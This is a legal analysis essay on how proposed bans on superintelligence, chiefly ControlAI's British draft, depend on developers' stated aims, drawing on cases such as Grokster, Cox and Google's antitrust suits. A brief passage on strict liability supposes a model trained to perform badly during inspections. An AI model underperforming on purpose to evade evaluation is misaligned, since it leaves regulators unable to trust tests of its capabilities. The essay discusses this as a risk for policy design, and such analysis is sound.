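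Courts must presume that the risk existed if the developer's work produced a material improvement in a precursor skill, or was materially connected with one. Proving this part of the offense requires no statement from anyone, because inspectors can require access to a model and test it. A developer that has never mentioned danger is therefore as exposed to the presumption as one that discusses it constantly. The draft doesn't specify whether a developer may rebut the presumption.

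Written warnings matter more when the court decides whether the developer behaved unreasonably. The court must consider how foreseeable the risk was, given the information the developer had, and whether it failed to act on "warnings, test results, or other indicators of risk". A company with a busy safety team will have more information and more warnings than one without. If it proceeds despite those warnings, its own records may be used to show that it behaved unreasonably.

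Ignorance is only a partial defense, because failing to consider a risk can also be reckless. Clause 13 limits the defense further by requiring ministers to prescribe precautions for AI developers, which must include filtering training data and identifying capabilities that could carry over into precursor skills. If a developer breaks these rules and the breach is materially connected with the risk, that establishes recklessness unless evidence shows otherwise. Much would therefore depend on regulations that nobody has written. If they required regular tests with written results, a developer that kept no records would be breaking the law. The draft lets ministers prescribe methods of evaluation but doesn't clearly oblige developers to use them.

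The court must also consider any extra precautions the developer took, except to the extent that they were meant to manage the dangers of superintelligence rather than prevent its development. If a company publishes a detailed plan for keeping a superintelligent system under human control, the plan helps to show that the company foresaw such a system, but it doesn't count as a precaution. This could discourage companies from publishing such plans. ControlAI might answer that the law is supposed to prevent superintelligence, and that a plan for controlling it presupposes that somebody will build it. Still, governments and other researchers would lose valuable work if companies stopped publishing these plans.

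Clause 22 extends liability to individuals, including employees, who share responsibility for someone else's offense or take part in it. To avoid liability, an employee must show that they did not intend to join in work that might amount to an offense, that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Suppose an engineer emails a manager to say that a project may be heading toward superintelligence, and then stays on it. The email is a reasonable step, but it is also evidence that the engineer knew, and it could defeat the defense because all three conditions are required. Raising the concern in person would carry less legal risk, but it would also leave less of a record for anyone trying to learn what went wrong.

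### What the government learns and how it can use it

Clause 12 allows ministers to designate major suppliers of computing power, who must then keep a register of their customers. The register must contain each customer's identity, the amount supplied, and the purpose "so far as is known to the provider". Suppliers don't have to ask about the purpose and customers don't have to volunteer it, so a customer that describes its plans in detail will have much more on record than one that writes only "research".

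Talking to a supplier could also start an investigation. Any supplier, designated or not, must report a customer if it knows or suspects that the customer is using the computing power in connection with an offense. A frank account of an ambitious project could create that suspicion. But a developer can't hide the size of its project by keeping quiet, since designated suppliers must report how much of their capacity the largest customers use. Officials could see from the register where the big projects are but would learn much less about what those projects are for.

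Clauses 12 and 37 let officials use information gathered under the Act only to carry out functions under it or to investigate and prosecute offenses under it. These limits would reassure a company worried about trade secrets or tax inspectors, but not one worried about prosecution for building superintelligence, because they expressly permit that use. British courts, applying human rights law, may refuse to let prosecutors use answers that an official forced someone to give, but they give much weaker protection to documents that already existed, so prosecutors could still use a truthful internal memo against the company.

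The same limits would keep much of this information from the public. After inspectors test a company's model, ministers could disclose only high-level or aggregated conclusions. They would have to give Parliament a yearly assessment of precursor skills and relevant research, but could put sensitive material in a restricted annex.

Companies would also have a reason to conceal evidence, since the penalties for concealment are lighter than those for developing superintelligence. An individual who develops superintelligence faces up to life in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Under clause 19, deliberate concealment carries at most two years in prison, a fine, or both. The clause also covers only information that clauses 12 and 13 require someone to keep or provide, which probably excludes most strategy memos.

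Suppose an executive would receive 20 years if convicted, and destroying a memo would cut the chance of conviction from 0.4 to 0.1. Destroying it would shorten the expected sentence by six years. Even if the executive were certain to receive the two-year maximum for concealment, the total expected sentence would still be four years shorter.

Other rules make destroying records less attractive once an investigation is under way. Under the draft, ministers could order a company to preserve specified records, though defying the order would carry at most two years in prison. Destroying evidence to frustrate an investigation can also count as perverting the course of justice, a separate offense in English law with a maximum sentence of life. A developer that expects these rules to apply will avoid writing incriminating memos, which neither the draft nor the older offense punishes.

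### The first months of the law

The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into law. Ministers would have six months from royal assent to make rules protecting people who report offenses. So for up to three months, someone could be guilty of a serious crime and have no protection under the Act for admitting or exposing it.

Even once the rules were in place, they would protect developers who disclosed accidents better than those who disclosed their aims. The self-reporting scheme covers accidental or unintended events, and a developer would have to show that it had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offense. Someone who informed on another offender before coming under investigation could also have their liability reduced. A developer that admitted it had deliberately pursued superintelligence, and had no one else to report, would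 not benefit from either provision.

The whistleblowing clause may also have a gap. It promises immunity from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4 of the Act, but the development offense is in Part 2 and the automated research offense is in Part 3. A court might still apply the immunity to those offenses, because the clause is meant to free people from fear of prosecution. The immunity might also cover employees who are liable only through clause 22, which is in Part 4. An engineer worried about prosecution would want clearer protection, which Parliament could provide by changing a few words.

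Timing also affects how much the law depends on what developers say. The draft defines precursor skills and accelerants partly by reference to regulations, but sets no deadline for making them. Until ministers make those regulations, neither category covers anything. Courts could not presume a substantial risk from an improvement in hacking ability, and nobody could commit the automated research offense. Prosecutors would have only the prohibition on intentional or reckless development, where a developer's stated aim is much more useful to them. The law could therefore penalize candor most in its first months, when companies are deciding what to stop writing down.

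Companies would also have time to clear out old plans, because the duty to obey preservation orders and the offense of concealment would not apply until the Act came into force. They could do this while the bill passed through Parliament and for three months after royal assent, as long as they respected their ordinary duties to keep records. Ministers could reduce these problems by having the regulations ready on the first day, and Parliament could bring the preservation powers into force at once.

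### Two labs, one research program

Suppose two labs in London rent the same amount of computing power and run the same research program after the regulations take effect. Each trains a model on programming and computer security. After a year, both models are much better at breaking into networks without help. They also choose and run many of the labs' AI experiments, and a manager reviews the results once a month.

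The open lab states in a strategy memo that it will reach superintelligence by automating its research. In March, its safety team tests the model, reports that the hacking results are alarming, and recommends stopping. The executives add some monitoring and continue. The quiet lab has no such memo and never tests for hacking ability. Its plans describe the project as a way to improve "developer productivity".

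| What prosecutors must prove | Evidence against the open lab | Evidence against the quiet lab |
|---|---|---|
| The work was designed to develop superintelligence | Strategy memo, supported by the research itself | The research itself and any testimony from staff |
| The work was designed to improve hacking ability | Training tasks and internal discussion | Training tasks |
| The lab was pursuing automated AI research | Strategy memo and experiment logs | Experiment logs |
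| There was a substantial risk | Presumption based on the safety team's results | Presumption, after inspectors test the model |
| The lab unreasonably disregarded the risk | March warning and the decision to continue | Lack of any sign that anyone considered the risk |

If prosecutors had to prove that the labs were trying to build superintelligence itself, the open lab would be in serious trouble and the quiet lab might go free. The quiet lab's lawyer could present it as an ordinary software company whose product had become unexpectedly capable. A former employee might contradict this, but prosecutors would need to find one who knew the founders' real aim and was willing to testify.

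The other charges are harder for the quiet lab to escape. Its experiment logs show AI systems choosing the direction of research without advance approval, and it can hardly argue that it set this up by accident. Its training tasks show whether it rewarded the model for breaking into networks. A recklessness charge is neither the easiest nor the hardest for it to escape. Both labs face the presumption of risk, but the open lab also ignored a specific warning. Against the quiet lab, prosecutors must persuade a jury that it should have looked for danger and did not.

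The draft sets the same maximum penalties for automated research as for developing superintelligence, so prosecutors lose little by choosing whichever charge is easier to prove. Suppose they have a 0.6 chance of proving that the open lab was trying to build superintelligence and a 0.1 chance of proving it against the quiet lab, while their chances of proving automated research are 0.7 and 0.6. If they bring the stronger charge in each case, the open lab's extra risk is 0.1. If they had only the superintelligence charge, it would be 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they show how an offense that prosecutors can prove from records of conduct limits the penalty on candor, even when another offense in the same bill depends heavily on what developers say.

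If both labs have a manager approve every experiment in advance, the automated research charge may fail against both. If it does, the strategy memo becomes decisive again unless the hacking charges can take that charge's place. The lack of wording on perfunctory approval in clause 6 is therefore more important than it looks.

If the open lab's executives had instead stopped the project when they read the March warning, the warning would help them by showing that the lab considered the risk and acted on it. If the quiet lab had stopped at the same time to save money, it would have no comparable record. A written warning is dangerous mainly to a company that ignores it, which is a point in the bill's favor. The strategy memo is different because nothing in the draft rewards a developer for having stated a forbidden aim, whatever it did later, although a court must consider cooperation with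 the authorities when it sets a sentence.

Critics can fairly reply that when the safety team writes the warning, it doesn't know whether the executives will listen. A lawyer advising the company beforehand doesn't know either, and may recommend discussing bad results before anyone writes them up. The draft does not directly address this problem unless ministers use their clause 13 powers to make testing and record-keeping compulsory.

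If the open lab's parent company were in California, the parent's records would create another risk. The draft applies only to activities in Britain, but it treats people who direct or materially influence those activities as engaging in them there. To decide who did so, a court may look at who set or approved the technical objectives. Minutes showing that a board in San Francisco approved the London lab's objectives could therefore expose the parent to prosecution in Britain. If the parent discussed those objectives only by telephone, its involvement would be harder to prove, although records of funding and staffing might be enough.

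### Presuming the aim

A presumption can make a law rely less on what developers say. Under a draft international agreement written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, anyone who carries out unauthorized work above set limits is presumed to have the prohibited aim. A court applying clause 8 of the British draft presumes only that a risk existed.

If both London labs exceeded the limits without permission, the MIRI presumption would apply to them equally. The strategy memo would be unnecessary, and a developer that talked openly about its goals would face little more risk than one that did not. In the earlier model, p0 would rise toward p1 even if investigators got no better at inferring a silent company's intent.

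What developers say would still matter in some cases. Below the limits, the presumption would not apply, so anyone trying to prove intent would have to rely on memos and interviews. Above the limits, much depends on whether the accused may offer evidence of a different purpose. If they may, innocent developers would want to document their work thoroughly. Guilty ones would want to produce similar documents, since misdescribing their work would help them more than staying silent. If no rebuttal were allowed, this incentive would disappear, but the law might treat a company that had failed to get permission for a large weather model as if it had been pursuing superintelligence.

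A developer might evade the limits by dividing a project among several companies or training runs, each too small to need authorization. If the limits concern computing power, better research methods also weaken them, because someone who learns to get the same results from half the computation can do in private what used to require permission. The authorities can respond by lowering the limits, but only if they know that the methods have improved, and a developer with a good method would have a strong reason not to publish it.

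### Banning dangerous capabilities regardless of intent

Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who writes about AI safety, would remove the developer's aim from the offense. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), Hernández argues for strict liability for precursor capabilities, which are abilities a system would have before it could cause a catastrophe. Hernández's examples are replicating without human help, acquiring resources on a large scale, and systematically deceiving people, though these are not meant as finished legal definitions.

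A law that defines the forbidden system by an outcome such as human extinction can't apply until nobody is left to enforce it. Hernández thinks legislators should copy nuclear agreements, which use measurable quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Enforcing those agreements doesn't depend on whether the material's owner has said anything about wanting a bomb.

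Hernández also responds to TsviBT, who had asked whether vague definitions were a problem when ordinary law is full of them. Hernández replies that courts can live with a blurred line between murder and manslaughter because a mistaken verdict is a tragedy for a few people and doesn't threaten civilization. Companies also exploit vagueness. Multinationals avoid most of the tax that legislators intended them to pay while staying just inside the law, and Hernández expects AI companies' in-house lawyers to look for gray areas in a ban in the same way. A ban that companies could avoid 80% of the time would be of little use.

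Strict liability would do more for candor about goals than any of the other approaches. If a model had a forbidden capability, both London labs would be liable, and the open lab's memo would not affect the verdict. That lab's founders could keep telling investors that they wanted to build superintelligence, at least until they built a model with a forbidden capability.

Strict liability might make developers less candid about test results. Somebody has to establish that a model can replicate itself or systematically deceive people, and the developer is usually the first to know. If a positive result creates automatic liability, the developer's safest course may be not to run the test, or to choose one the model will probably fail. A developer could also train the model to perform badly during inspections, or spread a dangerous combination of abilities across several systems. A regulator would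 need to run its own tests, without warning and with full access to the model, for strict liability to work well, especially during training, when a capability may appear before anyone has looked for it.

Hernández wants penalties strong enough that companies can't treat them as a business expense, and complains that the European Union's AI Act relies on fines. But British and American courts are usually reluctant to read a serious criminal offense as requiring no guilty state of mind. Some of Hernández's examples, such as European product liability, involve compensation rather than prison. Under American export controls, another example, authorities can impose civil penalties without proving intent, but criminal punishment requires a willful violation. A legislature could follow that pattern by shutting down any project with a forbidden capability and imprisoning only people who knowingly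 built it. What developers said would then matter again in the criminal trial, but protecting the public would no longer depend on it.

### Banning a capability and punishing attempts

The American bill is close to this combination, though its sponsors changed its definition of superintelligence in September 2026. Sanders and Casar's early summary included systems that merely match human performance, but the text unveiled on September 23 covers those that exceed it in most domains or tasks, according to Stan.

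The change makes the ban less likely to catch products already on sale, but what companies say about those products still matters. A developer that advertises a model as better than human experts at most kinds of work has come close to admitting that it meets one of the legal tests. The developer could protect itself by making more modest claims, or by publishing results only for tasks that people still do better. A ban based on capability can therefore penalize companies for being candid about what their models can do, even if it doesn't depend on the companies' goals.

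Developers' goals matter again in the penalties for attempts to violate or circumvent the ban, which for companies amount to a "corporate death penalty". In American federal law, an attempt generally requires both intent to commit the crime and a substantial step toward it. Before superintelligence exists, an attempt may be the only crime that prosecutors can charge under the permanent ban. The bill would then rely on intent at the stage when the ban is supposed to work, and the open lab's memo would again be excellent evidence. The alternative is to treat "develop" as covering unfinished work, but a court would still need some way to decide whether a half-trained model was on its way to becoming superintelligent.

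The word "circumvent" creates a similar difficulty. A company that stops a training run at 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold for the bill's temporary pause, may simply be obeying the law. The same conduct would look like circumvention if an executive had written that the company should split one large project into several runs of that size to escape the pause. A company that didn't write down that motive could make the same decision and describe it as a budget limit.

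For most practical purposes, though, the pause and the separate ban on systems with precursor characteristics matter more than the permanent ban, and they depend much less on anyone's aim. According to Roll Call, the precursor characteristics include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Regulators could enforce both measures largely from computing records and tests. If these measures stopped the dangerous projects early, prosecutors would seldom need to argue about whether a company was trying to build superintelligence.

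After the pause, companies would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. A company could no longer proceed without disclosing its project, but it would choose how to describe it. The quiet lab would submit a plan about developer productivity. Officials could learn more by asking about the training tasks, the expected capabilities and how much of the research AI systems would do on their own, because false answers to these questions would be easier to expose later than a false statement of purpose.

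## Court cases in which stated purpose decided liability

Courts already decide cases in which the same product or business practice can be lawful or unlawful depending on the defendant's purpose. The cases below show how much a defendant's words add to other evidence, and how companies changed their habits after seeing others lose. None concerned superintelligence, and several were civil suits, in which a plaintiff need only show that a claim is more likely true than not.

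### The companies that wanted Napster's users

In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Sony was not liable for copyright infringement by buyers of its Betamax video recorder. Sony knew that some customers would copy programs illegally, but the Court ruled in its favor because the recorder also had substantial lawful uses. Twenty years later two software companies, Grokster and StreamCast, relied on that ruling to defend giving away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. A statistician working for the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files on Grokster's network were copyrighted, but people could also use the network to share Shakespeare's plays, and neither company could see what its users copied. A trial court and an appeals court both ruled for the companies.

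The Supreme Court revived the studios' suit in *MGM v. Grokster* in June 2005. In its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Court held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the device also has lawful uses. The plaintiff must prove that object through "clear expression or other affirmative steps". Knowing that customers will infringe is not enough. According to the summary in the Supreme Court Reporter (2009), offering ordinary services such as technical support and product updates is not enough either.

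StreamCast had clearly expressed its purpose in writing. While record companies were suing Napster, the best-known file-sharing service, a StreamCast executive wrote in an email that the company would be ready to "capture the flood" of Napster's 32 million users if a court shut Napster down. StreamCast's chief technology officer wrote that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because a lawsuit would bring publicity. The company also drafted advertisements aimed at Napster's users. The studios could not show that StreamCast had published them, but the Court held that even unpublished drafts revealed the company's purpose. StreamCast would therefore have gained little by avoiding public statements, since its internal documents also counted as evidence.

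Grokster had written less, and the Court called the evidence against it "sparser but revealing". Grokster had launched a program named Swaptor, inserted hidden codes in its website to attract people searching for "Napster", and sent a newsletter promoting access to popular copyrighted music.

The Court also considered the companies' conduct. Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both sold advertising, so they earned more as their users copied more. The Court said that neither fact could prove an unlawful purpose by itself, but both counted against the companies when combined with the emails and advertisements. A company's statements can thus be evidence in themselves and also determine how a court interprets conduct that would otherwise be ambiguous.

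All nine justices agreed on this rule, but they disagreed about whether the companies would have been liable without it. Justice Breyer and two colleagues thought the Betamax rule protected the companies. Justice Ginsburg and two others thought infringement on this scale, with so little evidence of lawful use, might make the companies liable whatever they had said. The other three took no position.

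Grokster settled within months. StreamCast kept litigating and lost in September 2006, and a court later ruled against the maker of LimeWire on the same grounds.

### What later developers learned

Donald Verrilli, who argued the case for the studios, said afterward that developers need to be "more careful" in drafting business plans, according to *Hollywood, Tech Still Sparring Over Grokster*. A developer could follow this advice either by making lawful plans or by describing unlawful ones more discreetly.

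Von Lohmann (2006), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave developers more detailed advice in a guide published about six months after the ruling. The guide warned that a court might treat any email, conversation or piece of marketing as evidence of intent, and that developers might be able to do little about this. They had more control over whether they encouraged infringement, so the guide advised them to check their advertisements, screenshots and replies to customers for anything that could look like encouragement. It also advised them to promote lawful uses "sincerely, and enthusiastically", collect testimonials from law-abiding users, and consider letting other companies provide any features that copyright owners found suspicious.

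Some of this advice would change how people used the software, and some would only change how the developer looked in court. A judge might struggle to tell a sincere developer from a cynical one, since both would end up with much the same website. Advice about avoiding liability can also become evidence. Viacom's exhibits in its copyright suit against YouTube include an earlier version of the guide, von Lohmann's *Peer-to-Peer File Sharing and Copyright Law*. A plaintiff might use such a document to suggest that a company had studied how to appear innocent.

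Giblin's *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities* (2012) reports that after Grokster, most commercial file-sharing companies, which had left evidence like StreamCast's, settled and closed. But the number of file-sharing projects listed on SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source software, rose from 2,180 in October 2007 to 3,502 in December 2008. Their developers had a fairly good idea of what behavior would make them liable. Giblin's *How litigation only spurred on P2P file sharing* explains that copyright owners could not win under Grokster's rule without evidence that a developer had set out to encourage infringement.

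BitTorrent is the closest comparison to Grokster. A study of 1,000 files shared through BitTorrent found that 89% were definitely infringing, about the same proportion as on Grokster's network, although critics disputed the method. But BitTorrent's inventor, Bram Cohen, consistently promoted it for lawful purposes and called people who used it for piracy "patently stupid". When Giblin wrote, no copyright owner had sued a provider of BitTorrent software for its users' infringement.

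Cohen may have meant what he said, even though the outcome looks like a reward for saying the right things. Edward Felten, a computer scientist whom Giblin quotes, concluded that Cohen was sincere. If so, the Grokster rule worked as intended, by separating people who wanted infringement from people who only made it possible. Tim Wu, a law professor, criticized the decision as an example of the "Miss Manners" school of jurisprudence, because it punished "loud scofflaws" while Apple's better-behaved iTunes might ultimately threaten record companies more.

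Giblin attributes the boom in file-sharing software less to discretion than to the way it was developed. Such programs cost almost nothing to write (one programmer wrote one in six lines of code), and many developers wanted no profit and often published their code for anyone to copy. Suing one developer therefore changed very little. Kazaa, by contrast, used a proprietary network, and after its owners settled in 2006, a survey found that the network's share of file-sharing traffic in Germany had fallen to 0.06%.

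Frontier AI resembles Kazaa more than BitTorrent in this respect, because the largest training runs cost far more than hobbyists can afford. A ban that stopped one outspoken developer would not bring thousands of replacements, so the growth in file-sharing projects is weak evidence for critics of intent-based bans. Von Lohmann's guide is stronger evidence, because in it a competent lawyer responded to a purpose-based rule by telling developers to be careful what they said.

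### Knowing about infringement without promoting it

The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) made knowledge less important to liability, and so made evidence of purpose more valuable. Cox, an internet provider, had received 163,148 notices in about two years identifying connections that people had used to infringe copyright. In that time it closed 32 accounts for infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury ordered it to pay $1 billion.

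The Court reversed that verdict in March 2026. It held that a provider intends infringement only if it encourages infringement or sells a service tailored to it. Cox knew that some of its customers were infringing, but internet access has many lawful uses, and Cox had warned and suspended some of those customers.

Sony pointed to candid messages in which Cox employees complained about the notices and showed more interest in keeping customers' payments than in acting on them. The messages embarrassed Cox, but they showed indifference to infringement, and Sony needed evidence that Cox wanted it. The majority mentioned the messages when it described the dispute but gave them no weight in its reasoning.

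Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had closed off other ways to prove intent. Sotomayor would have let courts infer intent when a defendant knew that a result was practically certain. For example, someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot a person may have intentionally helped with the shooting, even without wanting anyone to be shot. Sotomayor complained that under the majority's rule a provider could, without risking liability, sell a connection to a customer who admitted that another company had cut them off for piracy.

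The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies over their users' infringement. It also suggests that Congress could specify what kinds of evidence are enough to prove intent. Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence has the same choice. If knowing the likely result does not establish liability and the technology has lawful uses, prosecutors will depend heavily on finding someone who stated the aim. If recklessness is enough, as in ControlAI's draft, they need such statements less, but messages like those at Cox expose the company to much more legal risk.

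### Antitrust and the careless speaker

American antitrust judges have debated for decades whether a company's aggressive language should count against it. In *A.A. Poultry Farms v. Rose Acre Farms* (1989), several egg producers accused a larger competitor of cutting its prices to drive them out of business. They had evidence that people at Rose Acre intended this. A jury found for the plaintiffs, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision.

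Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, thought the evidence of intent was worse than useless. Every vigorous competitor wants to take its rivals' customers, he reasoned, so a wish to destroy rivals doesn't distinguish an unlawful scheme from ordinary competition. He also thought that lawyers who search company files for phrases that will shock a jury make trials more expensive and verdicts less accurate. He asked instead whether Rose Acre could have raised prices later to recover its losses, and concluded that it could not because so many other egg producers were ready to expand.

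Easterbrook drew on Richard Posner, who had made a different argument in his 1976 book *Antitrust Law*. Posner wrote that the availability of evidence of intent is "often a function of luck and of the defendant's legal sophistication". Executives who understand antitrust law leave no written trace of a bad purpose, while those who don't may describe innocent behavior so clumsily that it looks criminal. A test of intent can therefore acquit guilty companies and condemn innocent ones.

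Easterbrook's argument applies only weakly to superintelligence. A company's statement that it wants to beat its competitors proves little, because nearly every company wants that. Far fewer companies are trying to build a system that exceeds people at almost everything, so a statement of that aim helps identify them.

Posner's argument applies much better. A small company might promise investors superintelligence while building software to answer customers' complaints. A large company might make a similar boast in its early drafts, but it would have lawyers to remove it. As long as the law required some proof of real work toward the goal, prosecutors could expose the small company's exaggeration by looking at its spending. They would find it harder to reconstruct what the large company had deleted or never written down.

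### Google's vocabulary and its deleted chats

Google behaved much as Posner had predicted. Microsoft executives' combative emails had featured prominently in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft in the late 1990s. When the Justice Department sued Google over its search business in 2020, it alleged that Google had told employees not to use words such as "crush" and "kill" when writing about competition, or to write that the company had market power. Google ran training called "Communicate with Care", which encouraged staff to bring lawyers into written discussions of sensitive subjects. That could make them look like confidential legal advice, which opponents in a lawsuit usually can't see.

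Google had also set its internal chat system to delete many messages after 24 hours unless employees saved them. It left that choice to employees even after lawsuits had created a duty to preserve relevant messages. Companies may legally choose their words carefully and routinely delete old messages when no lawsuit or investigation is expected, but they may not destroy evidence once they have a duty to preserve it. Three federal judges had to decide what to do about the missing chats.

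Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over its app store. In 2023 Judge James Donato, who heard the case, found that Google had intentionally let chats disappear to keep them out of the litigation. At the trial that December, he told jurors that they could assume the missing messages would have been unfavorable to Google, but did not have to. The jurors found for Epic, but they had also heard weeks of other evidence, so nobody can say how much the instruction mattered.

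Judge Amit Mehta, who decided the search case in August 2024, wrote that Google had trained its employees "rather effectively" not to create bad evidence, and that the case lacked the openly hostile messages found in Microsoft's files. He still ruled against Google, largely because of contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers, and their effects on competitors. He declined to penalize Google for the lost chats because doing so would not have changed the result, but warned that the company might be penalized in a future case.

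In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found Google liable in a case about advertising technology. She based her finding on the testimony and the documents that survived, so she saw no need to draw conclusions from those that didn't, although she wrote that Google's conduct might well deserve sanctions.

Google lost all three cases despite its caution. Antitrust law let judges examine other evidence, including Google's agreements with phone manufacturers, which it could not have made disappear by deleting its own chats because the manufacturers had them too. If liability had depended on what Google wanted, Mehta would have had to give much more weight to the missing evidence. The case also shows that a company can keep up this kind of discipline for years, since Google became one of the most valuable companies in the world while telling employees to avoid certain words. However, avoiding the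 phrase "market power" is easier than running a research program without naming its goal.

The instruction that Donato gave has limited power to deter companies from keeping discussions out of writing. American courts can give it for lost electronic messages only when a party had a duty to keep them and destroyed them to deprive an opponent of them, so it can't be used against a company whose executives always discussed the subject by telephone. Once records exist, American criminal law is harsher than ControlAI's draft, since destroying them to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison. But like the draft, it doesn't punish people for never creating records.

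### Drugs labeled "not for human consumption"

The Federal Analogue Act of 1986 lets American prosecutors treat an unlisted chemical as an illegal drug if it closely resembles a banned one and the seller intends people to consume it. Because of the intent requirement, the law doesn't cover chemicals meant for laboratories and factories. Sellers of synthetic drugs responded on a large scale by marketing stimulants and imitation cannabis as bath salts, incense or plant food, in packets marked "not for human consumption."

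Courts let juries disbelieve a product's stated purpose. Jim Carlson sold drugs labeled as incense at the Last Place on Earth, his shop in Duluth, Minnesota, where the customers who lined up outside plainly weren't there for ordinary incense. In 2013 a jury convicted him on dozens of counts, including misbranding charges that prosecutors could bring because of the packaging. The judge sentenced him to more than 17 years.

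The seller's knowledge could still be difficult to prove. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), McFadden had supplied a Virginia shop with stimulants whose packets carried the usual disclaimer, while comparing them to cocaine and crystal meth. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to show that he knew either that the law controlled the substances or what features made them analogues. The case went back to the appeals court, which upheld some of the convictions and threw out others. Recorded phone calls in which McFadden discussed the drugs were important evidence for the convictions it upheld.

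A drug seller can't keep the product's purpose secret from everyone, because customers want to know what it will do to them. An AI developer can hide its purpose from more people, since those who buy a coding assistant don't need to know that its maker is also using it to build superintelligence. But the developer's engineers and major investors do need some idea, and any of them could become a witness.

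Congress made the label even less useful in 2018. It provided that the absence of marketing or labeling for human consumption is not enough by itself to show that a seller didn't intend the product to be consumed. It also told courts they could consider the product's price and whether it worked for its advertised purpose. If a tiny packet of "bath salts" costs $30 and does nothing for a bath, the label isn't very convincing. A court could examine an AI project in the same way. If a company spends £10 billion on a system it describes as an office assistant, and its own forecasts show that office customers will never pay for more than a tenth of that, the court would have reason to question the description. Such evidence is less reliable for AI, however, because technology companies often lose money for years on products they honestly hope to sell.

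The Analogue Act was slow to use even without the problem of labels. Chemists argued in each trial about whether two molecules were "substantially similar", and a verdict on one substance didn't settle the status of the next. Congress therefore began to list synthetic drugs directly, adding 26 in 2012. For a listed drug, prosecutors don't have to prove that the seller meant people to consume it, but they must still prove that the seller knew they were dealing in a controlled drug.

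Manufacturers then altered their molecules to escape the lists. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration responded by temporarily banning a whole class of fentanyl-related chemicals, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. Drug law had moved well away from a test of purpose toward a conduct-based trigger, which was possible because chemists can define a family of molecules precisely. Nobody can yet define the training methods that lead to superintelligence nearly as precisely, so a legislature that copied this approach would have to update its list often or accept a class that covered much harmless research.

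### Judging purpose from the product

A court can also interpret the word "intended" in a law objectively. The Supreme Court did this in *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994), which concerned an Iowa business that sold pipes and other equipment. Federal law prohibited the sale of items "primarily intended or designed" for use with illegal drugs. The Court held that "primarily intended" referred to how customers were likely to use an item, not to what the seller privately wanted. Prosecutors also had to prove that the seller knew of this likely use. The Court upheld the convictions of the business and its owner, Lana Acty.

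Under this approach, a seller gains little by leaving private hopes out of written records. A sign reading "for tobacco use only" doesn't change what people normally do with a particular pipe. But the seller's words still matter, because under the law, courts were to consider the instructions that came with an item and how the seller advertised and displayed it. The seller's other knowledge could matter too.

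An objective test would help the open lab in the earlier comparison of two London labs that run identical research. If the question was where such research was likely to lead, the open lab's strategy memo would add little to the evidence that the research itself provided against both labs. The memo could still help to show that the open lab's executives knew where the research was likely to lead. A jury would also have much less evidence than in Acty's case. Witnesses can draw on long experience to describe how people usually use drug pipes. No research program has produced superintelligence, so experts would have to predict where the work was heading, and the defense would probably find experts who disagreed.

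### The legal answer to the chilling argument

In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that people will censor themselves if prosecutors can quote them. Todd Mitchell, a young Black man, had urged a group to attack a white boy, and they beat the boy so badly that he spent four days in a coma. The assault normally carried a maximum of two years in prison. Because the jury found that Mitchell chose the victim because of his race, the maximum rose to seven years, and Mitchell was sentenced to four.

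Mitchell argued that the law would discourage people from expressing bigoted opinions, since a prosecutor could later use them to prove a racial motive. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the First Amendment does not stop prosecutors from using speech to prove motive or intent. It also thought the predicted chill "too speculative," because a person would have to hide an opinion out of fear that they would later commit a serious crime and somebody would repeat the opinion at trial. But the Court endorsed a warning from an older treason case that judges should scrutinize a defendant's past statements with care before admitting them.

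This prediction is persuasive about people like Mitchell, since most people don't plan their conversations around an assault they might commit in ten years. It is much less persuasive about companies with legal departments. A developer subject to a ban would know which of its current projects might be illegal, and its lawyers would know what prosecutors had to prove. Von Lohmann told developers to watch their words within months of a Supreme Court decision, and Google taught its staff what not to write about competition. Both examples show companies or their advisers considering how their words might later be used against them, which the Court found so unlikely in Mitchell's case. Statistical studies of corporate silence would be needed to show how common or harmful this behavior is.

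A developer could still lose a constitutional challenge. The Court upheld the law mainly because the Constitution permits the use of speech as evidence of intent, which would hold even if the chilling effect were severe. In *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977), the Court also reasoned that businesses are unlikely to be deterred from advertising because they profit from it. Defenders of intent-based bans make the same point when they argue that developers need to impress investors and recruits.

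The Court has sometimes taken the danger of self-censorship more seriously. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), it required prosecutors in threat cases to prove that the speaker had at least recklessly disregarded the risk that the words would be taken as a threat, because people might otherwise avoid lawful speech for fear of being prosecuted. But Counterman's crime was the speech itself, whereas a ban on building superintelligence would punish the building and use the developer's words as evidence, which makes it much closer to *Mitchell*. British judges would apply a different law of free expression, but they seem unlikely to be more sympathetic to a company that objects to prosecutors reading its strategy memos. Legislators who want developers to speak freely will probably have to protect that speech by statute.

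### Which cases needed the defendants' words

The table gives a rough estimate of what would have happened in each case if the defendants had said nothing incriminating. The estimates are rough because no court tried the same facts both with and without the incriminating statements.

| Defendant | Incriminating words | Likely result without them |
|---|---|---|
| StreamCast | Emails and draft advertisements | Good chance of winning, as it had in two lower courts |
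| Grokster | Newsletter and "Napster" search codes | Better chance of winning, though its business model looked bad |
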